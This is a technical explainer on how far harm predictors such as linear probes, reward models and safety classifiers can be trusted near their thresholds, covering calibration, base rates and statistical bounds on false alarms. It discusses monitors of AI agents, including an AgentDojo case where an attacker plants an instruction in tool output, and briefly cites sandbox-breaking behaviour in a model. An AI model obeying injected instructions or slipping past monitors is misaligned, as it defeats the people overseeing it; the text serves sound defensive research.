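# How far simple learned predictors of harm can be trusted near their decision boundary

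## Scores, thresholds and the decision boundary

A harm predictor is a learned model that outputs a score for how likely or how severe a harm is. AI developers attach such predictors to their language models to judge whether a request, an answer or an action is harmful. The system blocks the request or takes some other step only if the score is above a set number, called the threshold.

Suppose a programmer pastes in the login code of a company's website and asks a language model to check it for security flaws, as defenders routinely do. A thief with a stolen copy of the code could make the same request in the same words. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) treats this double use as the central dilemma of AI security. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) classes such code reviews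 as "hard negatives", harmless requests that look like attacks. While the model reads the programmer's request, the predictor computes a score, say 0.03. If the threshold is 0.05, the request passes and the programmer never notices the check. If the programmer had also asked for a working demonstration of the flaw, the score might have been 0.08, and the system would have stepped in.

Developers decide what happens when a classifier steps in. According to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), safety classifiers in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 block exploit generation and penetration testing (trial attacks on a system, normally with its owner's consent), and an older model answers instead. Organisations that do security work can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos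 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. When Anthropic announced an earlier version in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Pogorelec reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% between versions 5.1 and 5.2, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. The drop in blocks isn't enough to confirm this, because a classifier that missed more attacks would also block less.

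### Three kinds of predictor

**Linear probes** read the inside of the language model. The model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of internal numbers, the activations, for each token. In a mid-sized model the list has about 4,000 entries at every layer. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and averages it over the text. In the notation of Kramár and colleagues, lightly simplified,

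$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ holds the activations at token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens and $w$ holds the weights. The probe adds a constant $b$ and applies the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The system acts if $\sigma(f(S)+b)$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. Developers fit $w$ and $b$ to texts with the labels "harmful" and "harmless", and leave the language model as it is.

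Since $\sigma$ is increasing, applying a threshold to its output is equivalent to checking whether $f(S)$ is above a fixed number. The decision boundary, the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold, is a flat surface in the space of averaged activations because each activation raises or lowers the score at a fixed rate, whatever the other activations are. If the true boundary between harmful and harmless inputs isn't flat, no choice of $w$ will reproduce it, a problem statisticians call misspecification.

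**Reward models** score a language model's outputs, and developers use the scores to train the model or to pick its best answer. Here a higher score means a better output, so the direction is the reverse of a probe's. The training data are comparisons: people or AI systems see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write as

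$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big).$$

The probability that answer $A$ beats answer $B$ on prompt $x$ is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. A lead of 2 points means that $A$ wins about 88% of the time, whether the rewards are 5 and 3 or −10 and −12. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons determine only these differences. Adding a constant to every reward, or a different constant for each prompt, would leave the fit to the data unchanged. The comparisons therefore don't provide a threshold below which an answer is harmful, and a reward of 3 may not mean the same on two different prompts. Like a probe, the reward model is often a weighted sum $\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$ of features that a language model computes from the prompt and the answer, although developers usually retrain the language model along with the weights.

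**Safety classifiers** are separate models that label text or images as harmful or not. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of them, one for what goes into the guarded model and one for what comes out, with training data that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. One way to build such a classifier is to fine-tune a language model to finish a fixed question about the text with either "harmful" or "not", as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, did. If $z_h$ and $z_n$ are the model's raw scores for the two continuations, and one ignores all others, then

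$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{text}) = \frac{e^{z_h}}{e^{z_h}+e^{z_n}} = \sigma(z_h - z_n).$$

A safety classifier ends with the same logistic function as before, but it first processes the whole text with its own layers, so it can represent far more complicated boundaries than a probe can.

Probes are crude, and the main reason to use them is cost. Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor about as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of running the system. A smaller monitor is still expensive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds roughly 25%. A probe adds little computation because it reuses activations that the language model has to compute anyway. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google,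 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. Probes also add less delay. If the system checks an answer while the model is still writing it, a separate classifier lags by at least one pass through its own layers, whereas a probe can compute its score while the model runs.

### Error rates and AUROC

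A threshold produces two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, though either can stay the same. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the false positive rate for every possible threshold.

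Researchers often summarize this curve by the area under it, the AUROC. It equals the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. But a deployed predictor uses a single threshold, and it can perform badly there despite a high AUROC. For example, a predictor could rank 1% of harmless requests, all of them from security professionals, above every harmful request, and the other 99% below every harmful request. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but it would catch no harmful requests at any threshold that keeps the false positive rate under 1%.

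Cunningham and colleagues, in their paper on reusing representations, avoid ordinary AUROC for this reason. They measure the area only between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic axis, because they found the catch rate at a single point too noisy. *Cost Curves* (2006), an older paper on comparing classifiers, quotes the harsher view that a summary over all thresholds is "worthless" when two ROC curves cross and one knows on which side of the crossing the application lies.

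### Where to put the threshold

If the predictor's score is a true probability, the best threshold follows from the costs of the two mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $C_{FP}$ the cost of blocking a harmless request and $C_{FN}$ the cost of letting a harmful one through, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and letting the request pass has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Blocking is the cheaper choice when $(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$, which rearranges to

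$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}} .$$

The standard source for this rule is Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1/100, or 0.01, and the system should block a request that is 98% likely to be harmless. Elkan gives a similar example in which a bank may be right to refuse a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. The band between 0.01 and 0.5, where the system blocks requests that are probably harmless, is a safety margin.

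The rule needs scores that match real frequencies (calibration), and many predictors don't supply them. For predictors that at least rank cases correctly, *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) describes trying many thresholds on labelled examples and keeping the one with the lowest total misclassification cost. Kramár and colleagues do something similar, picking the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. The false positive rate on hard negatives, such as the programmer's code review, therefore counts one twenty-fifth as much as the rate on ordinary traffic. Choosing these weights requires a judgement about who should put up with the mistakes, which data can't supply.

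The choice of weights strongly affects the error rates. In an earlier round, when missed attacks had a weight of 1, the averaged linear probe missed about 30% of short attack prompts and flagged under 3% of short hard negatives. With a weight of 5, it missed about 14% and flagged about 11%.

### When harm is rare

Error rates describe harmful and harmless cases separately, so they don't show how many there are of each. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. The table compares having no predictor with using one that catches 90% of the harmful requests, at two false positive rates. The last column is a weighted total of errors, with 1 for each false alarm and 99 for each miss.

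| | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 0 | 0 | – | 9,900 |
| False positive rate 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 10,989 |
| False positive rate 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% | 1,490 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct. With the harms assumed here for misses and false alarms, the predictor then does more harm than it prevents, even though it catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests. A miss would have to be more than about 111 times as harmful as a false alarm for the predictor to be worth using. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, about 15 flags in 100 are correct and the predictor is clearly worth using. Catching all 100 harmful requests at that rate would raise the share of correct flags only from 15% to 17%.

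Some systems can reach the lower rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues report that a probe and a safety classifier together flagged 0.05% of the queries in a month of real traffic. That figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, so the false positive rate can't have been noticeably higher. It doesn't measure how much of the traffic was harmful, and the 1 in 10,000 used here is only an assumption.

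Security engineers faced the same arithmetic long before language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small computer network with a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to start ignoring the alarms. When a detector blocks automatically, its false alarms affect users instead.

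Rarity also changes what a score means. Developers often train on far more harm than they will meet in use: Cunningham and colleagues, in the representation paper, used about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Elkan proved how to convert a probability from one base rate $b$ to another, $b'$. In terms of odds, the conversion is a single multiplication:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)} .$$

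If half the requests in training were harmful but only 1 in 10,000 is harmful in use, the odds of harm must be divided by 9,999. A score of 0.99 then corresponds to a real probability of just under 1%. A developer who wants to block requests at a probability of 0.01 should therefore set the threshold on the raw score at about 0.99. That looks reckless, but the two thresholds are equivalent. The conversion holds only if the harmful requests in use resemble the harmful ones in training, and the harmless requests resemble the harmless ones.

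The 15% in the table is an average over all flagged requests, including the blatant ones. If the predictor ranks well, a request that only just crosses the threshold has a less than 15% chance of being harmful. The cost rule has to hold for this marginal request, and it can fail there even when the average satisfies it.

### Two senses of "near the boundary"

People who call a request "borderline" may mean that its score is close to the threshold, or that a small change of meaning would turn it from harmless to harmful. A request often has one of these properties without the other.

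Anyone with access to a text's score can calculate how close it is to the threshold, but that distance depends on the predictor and changes when the developer retrains the probe or moves the threshold. A harmless text can score near the threshold because of an unusual format or a few alarming words. How close a request is to being harmful depends instead on the request and the world. "Find the flaws in this code so that I can fix them" is very close, because replacing "fix" with "use" makes it harmful. Kramár and colleagues build test data around such pairs: conversations that escalate into an attack over several turns, and others that start similarly but never turn malicious.

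A text can be far from the predictor's decision boundary but close to the real boundary between harmful and harmless text. A linear probe's score depends only on the component of the averaged activations along the direction $w$, so a change of wording that shifts that average at right angles to $w$ does not change the score. Averaging also reduces the effect of small edits. Ten altered tokens in a text of 2,000 are half a percent of the tokens averaged, although they may also alter the activations at the tokens after them.

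A programmer and a thief can send identical requests, and even the best possible predictor must give both the same score if it reads only the request. An intermediate probability is then the right answer, and better training won't move it closer to 0 or 1. Anthropic's verification programmes help because they add information about who is asking.

It is harder to deal with a confident low score on a request that really is one word away from a harmful one. If the probe gives it 0.001, the same as a question about soup, any threshold low enough to catch the harmful version will also block the question about soup.

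## Whether scores and error rates mean what they say

The cost rule for thresholds works only if requests scored 0.01 turn out harmful 1% of the time. A developer who distrusts the scores can instead pick a threshold that flags, say, 5% of harmless requests, which doesn't require the scores to be probabilities. Both approaches rest on claims about frequencies, which anyone with enough labelled cases can check by counting.

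### Calibration

With $s$ for the score, a predictor is calibrated if

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid s = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p .$$

If a predictor is calibrated, 80% of the requests it scores at 0.8 are harmful. A calibrated predictor can still be useless. If 2% of all requests are harmful, a predictor that gives every request a score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Calibration is also a property of groups, so the requests that score 0.8 could be a mixture of some that are certain to be harmful and others that have a 50% chance of being harmful. Statisticians call the variance of the true probabilities within such a group the grouping loss.

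Few requests have exactly the same score, so researchers sort them into bins and compare each bin's average score with the share of its requests that are harmful. Plotting the shares against the averages gives the reliability curve. A calibrated predictor's curve follows the diagonal, and where the curve runs below the diagonal, the scores are too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

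$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,h_b - \bar s_b\,\bigr| ,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ requests, $h_b$ is the harmful share and $\bar s_b$ the average score. Here is an invented example with 1,000 requests and three bins.

| Scores in the bin | Requests | Average score | Harmful share | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 800 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.0080 |
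| 0.1 to 0.8 | 150 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0300 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of about 5%.

The simplest common repair is temperature scaling. The developer divides the number $z$ that goes into the logistic function by a constant $T$ and uses $\sigma(z/T)$ as the new score. The developer chooses $T$ using labelled cases that were not used in training. If the predictor is overconfident, $T$ is above 1, which moves all scores towards 0.5. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.09.

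Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the AUROC, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions as before. Decisions at a more cautious threshold can change a lot. If $T = 2$, a threshold of 0.01 on the scaled score corresponds to about 0.0001 on the raw score. Temperature scaling can't correct for a change in how common harm is, because that correction adds a constant to $z$ and temperature scaling only divides $z$ by $T$.

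### Errors that the average hides

The example has a low ECE of 5%, but none of its three bins is off by 5 points. A developer who blocks at 0.9 relies on scores in the top bin, which are 25 points too high.

At a threshold of 0.01 the problem is harder to notice. Suppose 2% of requests with a score of 0.005 are harmful. Under the cost rule the system should block all of these requests, but it lets them all through. Their score is only 1.5 percentage points too low, so if they make up a tenth of the traffic, they add just 0.15 points to the ECE. A bin from 0 to 0.1 might not show the error at all, because it mixes requests from both sides of the threshold.

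Papers on safety classifiers often use a version of ECE that misses even more miscalibration. It compares the classifier's confidence in its own verdict with the share of verdicts that are correct, so a request with a harm score of 0.03 counts as "harmless, 97% confident" and shares a bin with requests at 0.97. If a predictor overstates harm by 3 points at both scores, 94% of its requests at 0.97 are harmful and none of those at 0.03 are. When the two groups are equally large, 97% of the verdicts are correct, which equals the average confidence, so the ECE is zero.

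ECE is still useful, because a high value proves that the scores are wrong somewhere. But scores with a low ECE can be wrong near a particular threshold. To check, a developer has to count the harmful cases in a narrow band of scores around that threshold. If harm is rare and the threshold is low, the band will contain very few harmful cases.

### How well calibrated safety classifiers are

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine open safety classifiers on twelve public datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, an early check that is now mostly of historical interest. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for answers (MD-Judge). Several models gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. On jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, WildGuard still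 classified very well but had an ECE of 34.9%. Temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on one dataset and applied to the others, barely reduced WildGuard's ECE (14.4% to 14.0%) and increased MD-Judge's (11.4% to 14.5%).

Newer classifiers do better, though unevenly. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, suspect that the usual training target is partly responsible. A classifier trained only to predict a one-word label can rely on any feature that separates the two classes in the training data, including a few alarming words. Their LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how likely the text is under each label. It uses a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns to restore hidden words anywhere in a text. The system hides about 15% of the text and measures how well the model restores the missing words when the label is "unsafe" and when it is "safe", averaging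 over three random choices of hidden words. It then applies the logistic function to the difference between the two log-likelihoods to get a probability of harm. This calculation assumes that harmful and harmless texts are equally common. In real traffic they aren't, so this score needs the base-rate correction as much as any other.

Over seven datasets, Lek and colleagues report an average ECE of 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard, against 13.84% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a strong conventional classifier. The averages cover a wide spread, as some of the separate results show:

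| ECE on | LLaDA-Guard | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (user prompts) | 4.0% | 7.7% | 12.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 16.0% | 7.1% | 26.9% |
| BeaverTails (answers) | 14.2% | 26.6% | 12.0% |
| PHTest (harmless prompts that look harmful) | 15.1% | 7.5% | 23.5% |
| Average of all seven | 8.8% | 9.5% | 13.8% |

The lead over Llama Guard 3, a model from 2024, is under one point, and each of the three classifiers comes first on at least one row. One classifier's ECE can differ by a factor of four between datasets, so a developer can't assume that a reported ECE will hold on new traffic. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the restoring method. Lek and colleagues compared it with the same model predicting only the label, and the restoring method did better on ranking and accuracy, but they didn't compare calibration.

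They also counted verdicts that were wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard's rate of such errors is "substantially higher" than LLaDA-Guard's, although Qwen3Guard ranks harmful cases slightly better on average. The rate is a share of all cases, not of all errors, so it falls if a classifier makes fewer mistakes or assigns them lower confidence. These errors are especially hard to catch because their scores are far from the threshold. Moving the threshold a little doesn't catch them, and neither does passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge.

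*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) shows that a classifier can give accurate verdicts and nearly useless scores. The paper compares two safety classifiers for conversations that may include images. ResponseGuard computes a probability of harm in one pass. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling with a single $T$. The other classifier writes about 238 tokens of reasoning before giving a verdict. It is about as accurate as ResponseGuard on answers, but 99.8% of its scores are at 0 or 1. A likely reason is that the written reasoning already contains the conclusion, so there is almost no uncertainty left about the final word.

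When scores are pinned at 0 or 1, the threshold can't control how many harmless answers are flagged. If 3% of harmless answers score exactly 1, any threshold below 1 flags at least that 3%, and a threshold of 1 flags nothing, so no setting flags 1%. When Na held the reasoning classifier to a false positive rate of 1%, its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, fell to about a tenth of its previous value. Running the reasoning several times and averaging the verdicts would still leave most scores at 0 or 1, because a fresh run changes only 2.5% of the verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images. Each run also takes about 10 seconds, compared with 0.07 seconds for ResponseGuard. These results come from a single reasoning classifier, and others may behave better.

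### When the same request gets two scores

A text's score depends slightly on the hardware that computes it. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of the additions affects the result, and on a graphics processor that order can depend on how many requests it handles at once. The same request might therefore pass at one time and fail at another if its score is close to the threshold.

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often this happens. It ran three open language models with different batch sizes (the number of texts processed together) and number formats, and compared the same probe's verdicts on the same example between two runs. When the probe read the end of the prompt, 0.076% of the verdicts flipped, about 1 in 1,300. When it read the twentieth token of the model's answer, 2.8% flipped.

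The increase comes almost entirely from changes in the text. When two possible next words are nearly tied, rounding sometimes changes which one the model picks, and the answer then continues differently. By the twentieth token, the verdict flipped in 12.9% of cases where the two runs had written different tokens, compared with 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched. Khatri found no flips in 201,960 comparisons that used 32-bit numbers and changed only the batch size. A developer can therefore remove most of the problem by computing more precisely, or by feeding the finished answer through the model again in a fixed way before probing it.

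At the twentieth token, 6,671 verdicts flipped one way and 6,813 the other. These flips nearly cancel out in the totals, so accuracy moved by only 0.31 points even though 2.8% of individual verdicts changed.

These probes classified film reviews and spam, not harm, and Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they work at low false positive rates on harder cases. The percentages also don't carry over to a monitor that flags very little traffic. The monitor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flags 0.05% of its traffic, so if 0.076% of all its verdicts flipped between runs, about three quarters of its flags would change. Nothing suggests that it is that unstable. A more useful measure for such a monitor would be the share of its flags that stay flagged on a second run.

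### Setting a threshold by counting

A developer who only wants a certain false alarm rate can ignore calibration. They can collect $n$ harmless cases not used in training, score them, and set the threshold at the $k$-th largest score. The system then flags any new case that scores higher.

Suppose the new case is harmless and exchangeable with the collected ones, meaning that all orders in which the $n+1$ cases could have arrived are equally likely. If there are no ties, its score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, and it exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top $k$. So

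$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{k}{n+1} .$$

If the threshold is the fifth-largest score among 100 harmless cases, a new harmless case drawn the same way has a 5/101 chance, or 4.95%, of scoring above it. Ties can only lower this chance. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses the same argument for a robot monitor, treating the highest score from each successful run as one case.

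Conformal risk control extends the idea from false alarms to other losses. The developer defines a loss $L_i(\tau)$ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case, which must never increase as the threshold $\tau$ rises, and then takes the smallest $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1\Bigr) \le \alpha .$$

The extra 1 is the new case's loss, assumed to be as large as possible. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, 100 cases and $\alpha = 5\%$ allow at most four false alarms, since (4+1)/101 is just under 5%, and the threshold is again the fifth-largest score. The loss could instead be the severity of the harm in a request that isn't flagged. That loss falls as the threshold goes down, so the search runs in the other direction, and the developer needs calibration cases that include harmful requests.

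*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that conformal risk control controls the expected loss. This is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but the developer uses only one. If the threshold is set at the largest score among 19 harmless cases, the false alarm rate averages exactly 5%. In any single deployment, though, the rate has a 38% chance of being above 5% and a 14% chance of being above 10%. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, object to controlling the average because a safety-critical system needs a bound that probably holds for the threshold it actually uses.

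### Why it takes 59 harmless cases

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses a bound that meets this requirement for activation monitors. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the largest score among $m$ independent harmless cases and wants to be 95% confident that the true false alarm rate is at most 5%.

Let $c$ be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The developer doesn't know $c$, but the threshold is too low only if it is below $c$, and since the threshold is the largest of the $m$ scores, that requires every one of them to be below $c$. A single harmless case is below $c$ with a probability of 0.95, so all $m$ are with a probability of $0.95^m$. This must not exceed 5%:

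$$0.95^m \le 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4 .$$

So the minimum is 59 cases. With 58, no finite threshold qualifies, because even the strictest choice, the largest score, leaves a risk of slightly more than 5% that it is too low. The same formula gives a minimum of 29 cases for a false alarm rate of 10%, 299 for 1%, and 5,990 for 0.05%.

With more cases, the developer can use a lower threshold. The $r$-th largest score is too low only if fewer than $r$ of the $m$ cases exceed $c$, and the probability of this is binomial. With 100 cases, this probability is 3.7% for $r = 2$ and 11.8% for $r = 3$, so the developer has to use the second-largest score. Conformal risk control would have accepted the fifth-largest from the same 100 cases, because its guarantee is about the average rather than the particular threshold chosen.

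Cruder bounds require more harmless cases. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves one that adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$ to the target, where $\delta$ is the permitted risk of error and $m$ is the number of harmless cases. At 95% confidence, it takes 738 harmless cases to bring that margin down to 5 percentage points. The inequality behind the bound holds for all thresholds at once, which is more than a developer with one threshold needs.

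The number of thresholds the developer tries matters because each additional attempt on the same cases is another chance to pass by luck. The rank $r$ avoids this problem because $m$ and the target determine it before anyone looks at a score. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a study of when to accept an image classifier's answer, searches over 315 rules and so divides the permitted 5% risk by 315. Uddin and colleagues claim that their search needs no such correction, but the testing principle they cite requires the search to stop at the first threshold that fails. Their algorithm starts with the most permissive threshold and continues past failures until one passes, so its real risk can be higher than stated.

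None of these bounds requires calibrated scores, because such a threshold depends only on the order of the scores. Uddin and colleagues, who worked with ordinary tabular data rather than harm, reduced their predictor's expected calibration error (ECE) from 18% to 6% and found that the share of cases it could handle changed by at most 2.5 points. However, a bound on false alarms doesn't limit misses, since a threshold above every score would have a false alarm rate of zero and miss every harmful case.

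### Whether 5% stays 5%

The proofs assume that harmless cases in use come from the same population as the calibration cases. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five jailbreak detectors on four language models when this assumption doesn't hold. They set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied them to harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. The thresholds often failed to keep the false alarm rate at 5%. One detector, which compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts, had rates between 11.6% and 27.2%. A linear probe on Llama 2 reached 19.8%.

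Sampling error can't explain results this far off. The curated prompts are tidier than what people type. Thresholds set on real traffic transferred better, which suggests using real traffic to set them. But a developer has no real traffic before launch, and someone has to confirm that the prompts taken from it are harmless.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) gives a starker example, for a guardrail that compares the text of AI agents' messages. Its threshold produced no false alarms in 192 calibration cases. If those cases had been independent and typical, the true false-alarm rate would have been below 1.6% with 95% confidence. On 192 new harmless cases with different templates and source formats, the rate was 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for another. Cases built from a handful of templates are also not independent, so 192 of them may contain much less information than 192 independent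 cases would.

A threshold can meet its target on average and still produce many errors near the decision boundary. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) set thresholds for several probes to catch 95% of harmful requests, and they caught 94% to 98% of new harmful requests of the same kind. The researchers then tried 70 harmless requests, each closely matched to a harmful one. Depending on the probe, only 1 to 22 of these scored low enough to pass, even though the probes had AUROCs above 0.99 on the broader data. An error rate for the whole population mostly reflects easy cases, and it doesn't bound the rate among requests that are one word away from harm.

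### An audit of activation monitors

In four settings, Gao applied these requirements together to test monitors that read a model's activations. Gao set each threshold from the order-statistic bound at 95% confidence, without using the test data. The table shows results for the monitors that also use information from the visible text. "Caught" is the share of target events that the monitor flagged.

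| Setting and target | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | 5% setting: caught / false alarms | 10% setting: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure: high-stakes requests | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% / 0.7% | 74.2% / 2.3% |
| LASR: the model will refuse | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% / 2.4% | 78.2% / 9.1% |
| AgentDojo: an agent will obey an attacker | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% / 0% | 57.9% / 20.0% |
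| ST-WebAgentBench: an agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

In the last row, the developer has 23 cases, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% rate, let alone 59, so Gao's procedure does not set a threshold. It would be wrong to report the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

AgentDojo is the only one of the four that involves an attack. An attacker plants an instruction in a tool's output, which is then read by an agent, a language model that uses tools. The monitor uses the activations at that moment to predict whether the agent will follow the instruction. Gao ran each case ten times. A case counts as a false alarm if any harmless run scores above the threshold, and as caught if any unsafe run does.

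A monitor that averages the activations over the whole text had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. It raised no false alarms either, so every score in the test was below the threshold. The AUROC compares single attempts, while the catch rate counts cases of up to ten attempts. Gao treats this monitor as a secondary analysis and calls the test too small, because the plan had required at least 40 unsafe cases. Even so, by the arithmetic that gave 59, catching 0 of 38 independent cases rules out a true catch rate above about 8% at 95% confidence.

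At the 10% setting, the error went the other way. The monitor that reads only the activations at the last token had false alarms in 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and the combined monitor had them in 15 (20.0%). The calibration set was large enough, and it gave an upper bound of 8.9% on the false-alarm rate. If the test cases had come from the same population, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The populations must have differed, even though both came from the same benchmark and Gao kept the model and code fixed.

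Counting by case rather than by attempt makes a large difference to the false alarm rate. If each attempt has a false alarm rate of $p$ and the attempts are independent, the rate over $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If attempts are independent, a 5% error rate per attempt gives a 22.6% chance of at least one error over five attempts and a 40.1% chance over ten. Attempts at the same task are rarely independent, and without that assumption the chance over ten attempts can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Keeping that chance to 5% over ten independent attempts requires an error rate of about 0.5% per attempt, which takes 585 harmless attempts to certify. Gao instead treats the highest score in each case as a single observation. This takes 59 cases with ten attempts each, nearly the same amount of data, and it works however the attempts within a case depend on each other.

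Monitors that check an answer repeatedly while the model writes it have the same difficulty. ResponseGuard's scores are well calibrated, but when it runs after every sentence with a threshold of 0.5, it interrupts 28.5% of harmless answers. Na chose that threshold to stop harmful answers early, so the repeated checks probably explain only part of this rate.

Gao explicitly rejects the conclusion that activation monitors don't work. They helped a good deal in two of the four cases. On high-stakes requests, adding activations to a monitor of the words alone raised the share caught at the 5% setting from 37.8% to 64.2%. On refusals, the share rose from 61.3% to 71.9% against a stronger text monitor. Both stayed well within the permitted false alarm rate, but they missed the requirement that a monitor catch at least 80% at both settings. Gao set that requirement in advance and doesn't present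 it as a universal standard.

Some of the shortfall may be fixable. With only 69 calibration cases, the threshold for high-stakes requests had to be the largest score, and the actual false alarm rate was 0.7%, well below the 5% allowed. More harmless cases would allow a lower threshold and probably a higher catch rate. For refusals, Gao also tried training a monitor specifically for false alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share caught at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% setting lowered the catch rate from 71.9% to 57.4%.

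## When the predictor cannot represent the harm

A predictor can meet its false alarm target and be well calibrated even if no setting of its weights could capture what makes a request harmful. A threshold set by counting can meet the target with almost any score, and calibration only requires a score to be right on average among the cases that share it.

### What misspecification is

Training a linear probe sets its weights $w$, which determine the probability $q_w(x)$ it assigns to input $x$ being harmful. Let $q(x)$ be the true probability. The probe is misspecified if no choice of $w$ makes $q_w(x)$ equal to $q(x)$ on all the inputs that matter. It is correctly specified only if the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, are a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant.

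Other problems can cause similar test errors but need different repairs. With too few training examples, a correctly specified probe's weights are off by chance, and more examples of the same kind bring them closer to the true ones. If the probe is misspecified, more examples only bring it closer to the best approximation it can represent.

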